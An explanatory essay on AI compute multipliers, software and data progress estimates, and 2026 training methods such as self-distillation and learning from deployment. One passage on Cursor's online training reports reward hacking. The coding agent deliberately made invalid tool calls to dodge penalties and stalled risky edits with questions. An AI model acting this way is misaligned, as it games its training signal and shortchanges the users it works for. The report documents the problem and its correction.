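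Even if Reed is right that an AI has to learn business by doing business, how long that takes depends on its sample efficiency. An AI that learned as quickly as a good founder might need to run only a few companies, and it could share what it learned with all its copies. But if it needed a thousand attempts at each decision, it would run out of money or willing customers long before it became good at the job.

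## What a compute multiplier is and where past gains came from

A compute multiplier measures how much training compute an idea saves, but not how it saves it. A method that needs half as many attempts has a multiplier of about two, and so does a method that halves the compute used per attempt. But only the method that needs fewer attempts would also help an AI learn work that nobody can rehearse, such as business, which it would have to learn from a few real companies.

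### How a multiplier works

Suppose f(C) is the performance that a training method reaches with compute C. An idea with a multiplier of m changes this to:

new performance = f(m × C)

On a chart with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the curve moves left by the same distance at every level of performance. The product m × C, called *effective compute*, is the amount of compute the old method would have needed to do equally well.

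Suppose a company is about to spend $100 million on a training run when its researchers find an idea with a multiplier of 4. The company can now spend $25 million to get the performance it planned, or spend the full $100 million to get performance that would have cost $400 million with the old method. If performance rises by five points with every doubling of compute, the second option adds ten points without requiring four times as many chips.

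The multiplier applies only to the part of training that the idea improves. If reinforcement learning takes a quarter of a $100 million budget and an idea makes it four times as efficient, the total cost falls to about $81 million, which is a multiplier of 1.23 for the whole run.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that real improvements combine to give less than the product of their separate multipliers, so two ideas with multipliers of 2 and 3 would together give less than 6. The researchers trained very small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with and without recent design changes. Four of these changes, measured one at a time, had multipliers whose product was 3.43, but undoing all four at once made a difference of only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it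 would run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Removing one change at a time therefore exaggerates how much each contributed, and a company that multiplies its researchers' separate results will overestimate its progress.

### Ideas that raise a ceiling

A leftward shift improves performance much less on a curve that flattens out, such as that of a fixed reinforcement learning recipe. The 8-billion-parameter model with a ceiling of 61%, again assumed to start at 30%, scores 45.5% after 2,542 GPU-hours. An idea with a multiplier of 4 would raise this by 13.5 points, to 59.0%. After about 20,000 GPU-hours the model scores 60.4%, and the same idea would add only half a point. The company could still save three quarters of its compute, but training further with what it saved would improve the score very little.

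Now suppose that a different idea raises the ceiling from 61% to 71% and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. Its multiplier depends on the score the company wants:

| Target score | Old method, GPU-hours | New method, GPU-hours | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45.5% | 2,542 | 1,961 | 1.3 |
| 60.0% | 14,900 | 4,290 | 3.5 |
| 60.9% | 50,400 | 4,550 | 11 |
| 62.0% | Never reaches it | 4,920 | None |

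A single number can't describe this idea, because it would look like a minor saving in a short experiment, yet no amount of extra compute can replace it above 61%. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the multiplier as a function of compute, and note that it may not be defined at all when the old algorithm levels off. If environment scaling does run into a ceiling, the multipliers of the most valuable new ideas will be the hardest to state.

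### How researchers estimate yearly progress

Epoch AI uses the term "software progress" for everything that reduces the training compute needed for a given capability, including better data as well as better algorithms. Researchers commonly measure it in one of two ways. They can choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. Or they can fit a statistical model to many systems at once.

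Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical model. They first combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that this score depends on training compute F and the quality of the software, b:

capability = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the part of its capability that comes from software. Families of models trained with the same recipe at different sizes gave an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Compute would have had to grow by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, to produce the same gain, so the central estimate is that software cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 6 each year.

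This estimate depends heavily on k, and only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data to estimate it. When k is low, extra compute adds little capability, so the formula gives software a larger share of the observed progress. The yearly factor is about 4 using Llama 2 and about 20 using Llama 3.1. Across all three families, the plausible range is 1 to 50.

Extrapolating from two models can produce even larger errors. In a 2026 review of the evidence, Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. More likely, xAI used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient software.

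The review also points out that the statistical models usually assume that every company has equally good software at any given time. Companies with better software may also tend to use more compute, so it is hard to separate the effects of software and compute. One critic calculated that true progress could be as much as nine times slower than a standard estimate. Progress is also hard to measure because companies seldom publish how much compute they use after pretraining, and they may train their models to do well on the benchmarks used to measure it.

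After allowing for all this, Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. The author adds that this guess might change from day to day. The guess is a reasonable summary of weak evidence, but that evidence supports "several times a year" much better than 10.

### Reaching the frontier and catching up with it

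Researchers disagree partly because they measure different kinds of progress. *Frontier progress* is how much better software makes the best models at a given amount of compute. *Catch-up progress* is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first achieves it.

Catching up is easier, partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, called the teacher. This is known as distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That is a multiplier of more than 30 only if the compute used to train the teacher is left out. Distillation also doesn't let a company pass its own best model. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distilling the best existing model reduces the compute needed to match its performance, but doesn't make a better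 model possible at 10²⁵ FLOP.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and draws a separate line for each level of capability. A weighted average of the lines gives a factor of about 60 a year, while the median gives 16. The paper's overall guess for the following year was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Even if 60 is right, a company at the frontier can't assume that better software will increase its own effective compute sixtyfold a year.

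Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured a different quantity, the cost of running models. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and October 2025. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers caused part of the fall. To isolate the effect of better software, the researchers looked only at open models, which anyone can host, so profit margins should be small. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

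| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 study, as listed in Epoch AI's review | Compute for pretraining | 3 (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute, most capable models | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 best guess | All training compute | 10 (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Training compute for catching up | 20 (2 to 200) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a model | 3 |

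The two estimates of 3 agree only by coincidence, since a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train. Frontier progress matters most for choosing between scaling environments and finding new ideas, because both are meant to produce abilities that no existing model has. Catch-up progress matters more to a smaller company that wants to know how soon it can copy those abilities.

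### Gains that grow with scale

So far the multiplier of an ordinary idea has been a fixed number, but some ideas save a larger share of compute in larger runs. The best-studied example is the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can directly access every earlier token in its context.

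Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of small sizes. As Epoch AI reads their results, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the advantage grows as a power of compute, these two points determine how fast:

m(C) = 6.3 × (C / 10¹⁵)^p

p = log(26 / 6.3) / log(30) ≈ 0.417

At 10²³ FLOP, which is 100 million times the compute of the smaller measurement, this gives:

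m(10²³) ≈ 6.3 × (10⁸)^0.417 ≈ 13,600

Extrapolating from two measurements suggests that an LSTM would need 13,600 times as much compute to match the Transformer. The measurements are only a factor of 30 apart in compute, and the extrapolation goes more than three million times beyond the larger one, so small changes in the inputs greatly change the estimate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) rounds the results of the same experiments to a Transformer advantage of about 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times at 10¹⁷. A power law through those points gives an advantage of only about 2,800 times at 10²³.

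Using all the runs is a better method. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to each network and found that the avoidable part of the loss falls with training compute C as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the Transformer. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067) to match a Transformer trained with compute C, so the multiplier grows as C^0.39. Their curves imply a multiplier of roughly 8,000 at 10²³ FLOP.

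That figure is also uncertain. They first estimated the total gain from all sources between 2012 and 2023 at 6,930, then revised it to 3,360. When they made the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Tuning adds more uncertainty. Switching off one standard LSTM setting improved a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and nobody has spent years tuning large LSTMs as companies have with Transformers. It is safe to conclude that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute over the tested range, but whether it reaches 1,000 or 10,000 at 10²³ FLOP is unknown.

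Gundlach and colleagues identified one other large gain of this kind, which came from the Chinchilla scaling law. An earlier scaling law, published by OpenAI researchers in 2020, had led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on. Chinchilla corrected the balance. The correction makes little difference around 10²⁰ FLOP, but is worth a factor of nearly 10 in the largest runs they consider.

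In the original version of the paper, the estimated gain from 2017 to 2025 is a factor of 21,400. The switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10, which leaves about 2.5 for everything else. According to Forethought, the gain would have been a factor of 155 if companies had made the same discoveries but never trained with more than 10¹⁸ FLOP.

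When gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of modern Transformer every year with more compute. Its software seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a slightly older Transformer, over which it has a constant twofold advantage. The 63% comes entirely from the added compute, since the company has invented nothing.

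### The case for new algorithms

People who think that a steady flow of new algorithms drives progress can cite Amodei, who has written that every leading AI company regularly finds compute multipliers. He says most are small, around 1.2, some are around 2, and very occasionally one is around 10. In early 2025 he guessed that together they amounted to about a factor of 4 a year.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that so much of this comes from better learning algorithms. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out that a factor of 4 a year for seven years is more than 16,000. He divides past improvements into five groups:

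| Kind of improvement | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| The learning algorithm, such as network design and optimisers | Probably less than 10 since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
| Methods that make long contexts practical | Probably very important, but he has no figure |
| Optimisations for particular chips and set-ups | Perhaps 20 over a crude early version, or 3 some months later, with a firm limit |
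| Better data, including distillation | Important, but he has no general figure |
| Changes such as learning from human feedback or training models to reason | Hard to express as efficiency |

A factor of 10 over this period is about 30% a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. For example, a company might use its chips at 60% of their capacity, buy many more, and find that the larger network reaches only 40%. If engineers then restore it to 60%, the company could record a multiplier of 1.5. But an outsider who had already counted all the new chips as extra compute would count the same improvement twice by including that multiplier.

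Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Training nanochat costs about $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to optimisations and 8 to better data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. The factors other than hardware multiply to 100 over seven years, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

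Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, while Amodei has a great deal. Companies also keep their best methods secret, so public experiments may miss important ones. But the small public tests support Byrnes's view of the improvements they cover. Gundlach and colleagues found that newer activation functions were worth a factor of 1.17 and newer ways of encoding word order a factor of 1.44, while changes to the learning-rate schedule were worth less than 1.05. They also found that papers introducing an improvement usually report much larger gains than later papers that test it alongside others.

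Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. They give these models a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage grows with compute, one estimating a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 at 10²⁰. These estimates differ widely, but if either is right, at least one important algorithm since the Transformer has produced a gain much larger than a factor of 2.

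### The case for better data

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that forecasters mislabel most of these gains, because they measure how much compute has grown and call the rest of the progress "algorithmic", although much of it comes from training data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but is far more capable. He attributes most of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people care about.

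Llama 2 was trained on mostly unselected web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge thinks Llama 2 probably still retains more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those. He also counts reinforcement learning environments as data.

Millidge offered little quantitative evidence, but he proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a small version of this experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because the datasets differed, they couldn't compare how well the models predicted text, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

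At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7. The older dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. The newer one draws on the whole web, and a trained classifier selects text that should improve a model's performance.

The separate gains multiply to 44 times, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, which is barely more than the gain from data alone. They report that the effects of data and recipes hardly depend on each other, because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores at a single budget. Even so, the compute multipliers for data and recipes can't just be multiplied together, and Gundlach and colleagues found the same for changes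 to the network.

The result is good evidence that data mattered more than design for small models on these tests. It may be weaker evidence for large ones. Patel and Han explain that a small model has little capacity and wastes much of it on poor text, while a large one can learn from nearly everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became harmful with enough compute. However, Gundlach and colleagues mention a larger comparison, using up to 10²² FLOP, in which the researchers reported a tenfold gain for their best dataset, although most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another.

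Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the work on model design. Much of it kept larger training runs from failing or made them fast enough to finish. Those improvements don't save compute in a run as small as 10¹⁹ FLOP, but without them companies couldn't have used their largest clusters.

### How the three accounts fit together

The accounts based on algorithms, data and scale seem to compete because the experiments behind them leave out different things. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their networks on the same data, so they could not measure gains from better data. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and stayed at small scale, so they could not observe the switch from LSTMs or much of the benefit of scaling Transformers up. Neither experiment included reinforcement learning.

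Scale, through the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, probably explains the largest part of the measured gain up to about 2023. It explains later progress less well. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. Small improvements to network design seem to have contributed least, although private methods and mixture-of-experts models could change that conclusion.

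This leaves out new ways of training a pretrained network, which may have been the most valuable ideas of recent years. Epoch AI's review lists a 2023 study that put individual improvements after pretraining at a factor of 5 to 30 each. It also lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on mathematics and science benchmarks as they would have from 10 times the training compute. The comparison with pretraining is imperfect because the reasoning models needed longer answers to achieve these gains. Reasoning training also depended on data and scale. Millidge points out that it only became practical once pretrained models were good enough to earn some reward.

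### What past gains imply for new ideas

If progress had come from many small algorithmic improvements, one more idea would have a modest and fairly predictable value. In a Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a multiplier of 4 is worth only about half a year of AI progress. At that rate, effective compute grows about 16-fold a year. If the compute in the largest runs grows 4.2-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues report, software has to supply a factor of nearly 4 every year to maintain the trend. Greenblatt therefore expects most exciting new ideas to keep progress on trend. He counts perhaps two breakthroughs in 20 years that clearly exceeded it: training large neural networks at all, and scaling up pretraining on text.

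If better data has been the main cause, companies have a good reason to keep building environments, but they also need ideas about how to build them. Greenblatt argues that a better way of making environments gives a company more useful tasks for the money it spends on them and also lets the model learn more from the same training compute. In a small example, the budget allocation that He and colleagues tested reached the same success rate with about 60% of the compute, a multiplier of roughly 1.7, without any change to the learning algorithm.

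On this account, scaling environments and looking for new training ideas partly overlap. But Greenblatt expects improvements in making data to carry over less well than other improvements to models built several years later. A set of tasks at the right difficulty for this year's model may be too easy for the next one. Patel and Han add that selecting better web pages uses up a limited stock, and they did not test whether artificial data can extend it.

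If scale has been the main cause of past gains, the most valuable ideas are rare ones that make performance rise faster with compute. A company that found one would have a reason to build larger clusters, because extra compute would help it more. Forethought's example is an algorithm that gives a compute multiplier of 3 today and 100 in a later, larger run. Forethought also argues that these ideas become easier to notice as experiments grow, because even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

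Small experiments can understate or overstate a method's value at scale. The Transformer's sixfold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP gave little sign of how important it would become, while strict data filtering can look valuable in a small run and do harm in a large one. Finding that a new method saves half the compute at one budget is therefore very weak evidence of its value at the frontier. Tests at several widely separated budgets would show whether the saving grows, and a run long enough for the old method to level off would show whether the new one can reach higher performance.

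## New training ideas and what each has been shown to save

Researchers have mostly tested the new training ideas of 2026 on small models and at a single training budget. These ideas include having a model learn from hindsight after each attempt, training it on the work it does for real users, letting it practise in simulators that it builds itself, and adapting its environments to its weaknesses. Learning from hindsight has the best measured saving, a factor of six on one kind of test, but much of its apparent advantage disappeared when other researchers tried it on new problems.

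### On-policy self-distillation

A failed rollout often produces more information than its score. In the voucher example, the test output shows that the price was 80 instead of 90, but GRPO uses only the fact that the tests failed.

On-policy self-distillation uses the rest of the information. The model first attempts the task normally. A copy of the same model, the *teacher*, then gets extra context, such as the error message or a correct solution. At each point in the original attempt, the teacher only assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training moves the original model's probabilities towards the teacher's. The aim is for the model to avoid the mistake next time without seeing the error message.

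Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a version called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). For a task x, an attempt y and feedback f, its loss is a sum over the tokens of the attempt:

L = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) )

Here π is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and y_<t is the part of the attempt before token t. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions p and q are the same and grows as they move apart:

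KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over every possible next token v. The update treats the teacher's predictions as fixed, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

Suppose the model's attempt at the voucher function is just two tokens, "price" and "− voucher", although earlier code has already subtracted the voucher. For simplicity, assume that only two tokens are plausible at each position:

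| Position | Possible token | Probability without the error message | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | price | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | total | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | − voucher | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | end of line | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The error message doesn't change the prediction at the first position, so that position adds nothing to the loss. The second position adds:

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ 1.11 − 0.28 = 0.83

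The total loss is 0.83, all of it from the token that caused the bug. The update makes the second subtraction less likely and leaves "price" alone, whereas GRPO would give both tokens the same advantage. This adds little compute, because rescoring an existing attempt is much faster than generating a new one.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 48.8% when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved form of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. On multiple-choice chemistry questions, SDPO brought the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to the same accuracy in 50 minutes as GRPO did in five hours on the same four chips. This is a compute multiplier of 6, measured on questions that the model hadn't practised.

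Chemistry was the best case, though. In biology, GRPO finished ahead with both models tested. And if reinforcement learning takes a quarter of the training compute, a sixfold saving in that stage gives a compute multiplier of only 1.26 for the whole run.

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a written solution to each maths problem instead of an error message, a method they call On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD). It uses one rollout of 1,024 tokens per problem, while their GRPO runs used eight rollouts of up to 16,000. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 42.5% on three maths contests after 100 steps of OPSD training, compared with 37.1% before training and 37.7% at best with GRPO.

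The larger models gained less. After 100 steps of OPSD, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models scored slightly below GRPO's best scores. They scored higher only when Zhao and colleagues also used the best score from any point in the OPSD run. The comparison counts generated tokens rather than total compute, so it doesn't give a compute multiplier.

### What happened on new problems

The coding result had a serious flaw. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, point out that Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same contest problems. Only the test cases differed, because training used half of the cases for each problem. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment but kept half of the problems out of training. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed after 200 steps:

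| Model | SDPO, practised problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3, 14B | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO taught the models to solve the problems they practised but made them slightly or much worse at others. For the two Qwen3 models, SDPO was ahead on the practised problems at 80 steps, where the original experiment had compared the methods, but GRPO overtook it after about 160. The fourfold saving therefore held only on practised problems and only early in training. No multiplier can be calculated for new problems, because SDPO never reached GRPO's score on them.

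The chemistry result held up better. In the repeat, with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SDPO scored 77.7% on new chemistry questions and GRPO scored 68.9%. But training on chemistry with SDPO lowered the model's average score in three other sciences and tool use by 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 1.6. Training on biology, physics or materials science had a similar side effect.

Adhinarta and colleagues also tested whether OPSD's gains come from the written solutions. They gave the teacher the right solution, the solution to a different problem, or none. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.0%, 65.1% and 65.3% respectively, up from 63.1%, so the solutions made no difference.

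Adhinarta and colleagues think OPSD mostly transfers a style of working. Qwen3 can answer either directly or after a long chain of thought. Zhao and colleagues used a teacher in the long-thinking mode and trained the model in the direct mode. When Adhinarta and colleagues tested the model's direct answers, its average score rose from 19.3% to 33.1% with a long-thinking teacher, but only to 19.5% with a teacher in the direct mode. The model trained with the long-thinking teacher had started to write long chains of thought even when that mode was off. This change is useful, but the model could already think at length before training.

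One possible reason for the poor transfer is that the teacher already has the answer and so expresses little doubt. Adhinarta and colleagues cite earlier work in which the teacher rarely used words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often come just before a model corrects itself. A student that copies this style without having the answer has fewer chances to catch its mistakes. SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, which Hübotter and colleagues had treated as an advantage.

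Another weakness is that after a mistake, the rest of the attempt builds on the error, so the teacher is judging steps it would never have taken. Dwarkesh Patel suggests in a Dwarkesh Podcast essay that the teacher could rewrite the attempt from the error onwards.

Memorising a problem does no harm when the only aim is to solve that problem. Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO on single contest questions that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. GRPO can't learn from such a question until an attempt succeeds. SDPO used the error messages to update the weights after each failure, and it needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding a solution. The saving in compute is smaller than threefold because the weight updates also use compute. This may be the method's most useful result for a company that wants the answer to one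 difficult problem.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, already uses self-distillation to train its coding agent, according to its announcement *Introducing Composer 2.5*. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the teacher sees the same conversation with a reminder of the available tools added. Training moves the agent towards the teacher's predictions for that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole rollout. Limiting the correction to a single known mistake could avoid some of the damage that SDPO did, but the announcement doesn't compare training with and without the method.

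### Learning from deployment

Patel estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their compute to serve customers. He considers it a waste that models learn nothing from this work, because deployment could show what customers need and which mistakes the models keep making. Learning from deployment means updating the weights of the model that everyone uses, based on users' reactions to its real work.

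Cursor did this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain, the training rewards suggestions that users accept. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

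0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model does best by making only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The training method needs users' reactions to the current model, so Cursor has to release each update before it can calculate the next one. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that rate is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model mainly learned to interrupt less, which is a valuable but narrow skill in an editor. The result can't be converted into a compute multiplier because Cursor doesn't report how much ordinary training would have produced the same improvement.

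Cursor later applied the method to its coding agent, with smaller gains. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Each cycle took about five hours and billions of tokens because the signal from users is noisy.

Training with real users didn't prevent reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to make one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor had to correct the reward in both cases.

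#### Too little data per user

Both systems train one model on everyone's reactions. Patel argues that this misses the main purpose of learning on the job, which is to learn what is specific to one employer. A person can learn a lot from a single working session, but a session contains far too little data for ordinary weight updates.

Cursor's Tab receives about 33 million requests in two hours. A programmer who made 10,000 requests a day would take nine years to produce that many. Cursor may not need all of them for an update, but even 1% would take one programmer a month. Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to adapt the coding agent to particular organisations, which have more data than an individual.

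Self-distillation could reduce the amount needed because it uses what people write as well as whether they approve. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) give the teacher the user's next message, which may point out a mistake or ask for a different style. After training on real conversations from the public WildChat collection, their models improved on tests of following instructions without getting worse at other things. The method could also adapt a model to an individual user. This is the most direct evidence against Patel's worry, although learning how somebody likes their answers is much easier than learning their job.

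#### Forgetting

A model that learns from one job after another also has to keep its earlier skills. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) made an optimistic case for doing this with a teacher that has seen a worked example. The hope was that a model would forget less if it learned from its own attempts, because the updates would change only what was necessary.

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared SDPO with GRPO by training a model on maths, science, tool use and coding, one after another. SDPO learned faster at first. After the maths stage, it scored 56.4% on maths, while GRPO scored 44.7% and the untrained model 32.7%. By the end, SDPO's maths score had fallen to 34.4%, almost back to the untrained model's level. Its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% before any training. GRPO finished above the untrained model in every category.

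Hübotter and colleagues found slightly less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO, but they trained on coding alone. In the longer experiment, the damage built up over several fields, which is closer to what happens in deployment. SDPO interfered most with tasks that were moderately similar to the training, while performance on very different tasks mostly improved. This is a problem in deployment, where a model's next task will often be similar to the last one but not the same.

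Part of the problem is that the teacher changes as the model does. If the model picks up a bad habit, the teacher soon has it too and reinforces it at every token. In the maths stage, Wang and colleagues' model averaged 65.3% over five tests when they kept updating the teacher quickly, and 71.8% when they updated it by an equivalent amount every ten steps and froze it in between. Refreshing it completely every ten steps gave 72.9%. Better schedules help within one field, but the experiment didn't test whether they prevent forgetting across several fields.

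### Practice in simulators the model builds for itself

A model with little real experience could also use that experience to build a simulator and practise in it, which Patel calls "dreaming". After a week at an accounting firm, for example, a model might write a copy of the firm's approval system, invent invoices like those it had seen, and try different ways of handling them overnight. It would learn from this practice by updating its weights, rather than by writing notes for its next session.

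The historical precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing system from a few years after DeepMind's AlphaZero. Patel says that if EfficientZero and a person each had two hours with an Atari game they had never seen, EfficientZero would probably win. It played dozens of simulated games for every step in the real one. This saved real experience by using more compute, so a compute multiplier would not measure the method's main benefit. The trade would be worthwhile for a new business, where experience is scarce and compute is comparatively easy to buy.

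Evidence from language models is much weaker. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several sources of practice, including GenEnv, in which a language model simulates the environment by generating a response to each action. An agent using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 61.7% of household chores in a text-based world without practice, 62.4% after practice in the original environment and 62.6% after practice in GenEnv. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The practice also produced only written advice, so the experiment doesn't test Patel's proposal to update the weights.

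Simulators that are real programs have done better. For example, practicing on websites invented by Kar and colleagues improved a model's performance on live sites. Those websites were general practice material, whereas dreaming requires a model to reconstruct a particular workplace from what it has seen there.

A simulator is limited by the experience it is built from. The model at the accounting firm could copy the steps for approving an invoice, but it would have to guess how the finance director would react to a late one. If it guessed wrong, more practice would reinforce the wrong approach. Patel calls the idea much more speculative than self-distillation because simulating the world is far harder than simulating a game.

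### Adapting environments to the learner

Developers can alter an existing environment so that it targets a particular weakness in an agent, instead of building a new one. EnvHarness, by researchers at Google Cloud and Washington University in St. Louis, does this without changing the environment's code. It can change the starting situation, for example by hiding a mug in a closed drawer, or the rules, such as by rejecting a software fix until the agent has run the tests. It can also join two tasks into a longer one. EnvHarness keeps the original grader, which avoids the unreliable graders that come with many generated environments.

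A second model chooses most of these changes. It identifies a weakness in the agent's attempts, writes a change and tests the agent again. If the altered task is impossible or too easy, the second model revises or discards it.

The main experiments built a *skill bank*, a collection of short written instructions drawn from the agent's attempts, which the agent can consult during later tasks. One such instruction is to run the failing test before and after a repair. The experiments improved the text in the agent's context without training its weights.

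Huang and colleagues compared three sources of environments on SWE-bench Verified, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent and 300 environments from each source:

| Source of the skill bank | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No skill bank | 47.7% |
| Generated environments | 50.4% |
| Original environments | 52.1% |
| Adapted environments | 54.8% |

The adapted environments were still producing gains at 300, while the other two sources had levelled off. Their lead over the original environments was only 2.7 points, about the same as the variation between repeated runs in a related comparison. But the adapted environments led by 2.7 to 3.7 points with all four models Huang and colleagues tried, so the advantage is probably real.

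The comparison gave each method the same number of environments but didn't equalize tokens. Adapting the environments takes many extra attempts. On the household chores, EnvHarness used 228 million tokens and GenEnv used 64 million, though on web tasks EnvHarness used about as many as cloning websites did. The paper doesn't measure how much the other methods would gain from the same number of tokens, so its results don't give a compute multiplier. The closest estimate of the multiplier from choosing environments well is still the factor of 1.7 from He and colleagues' budget allocation.

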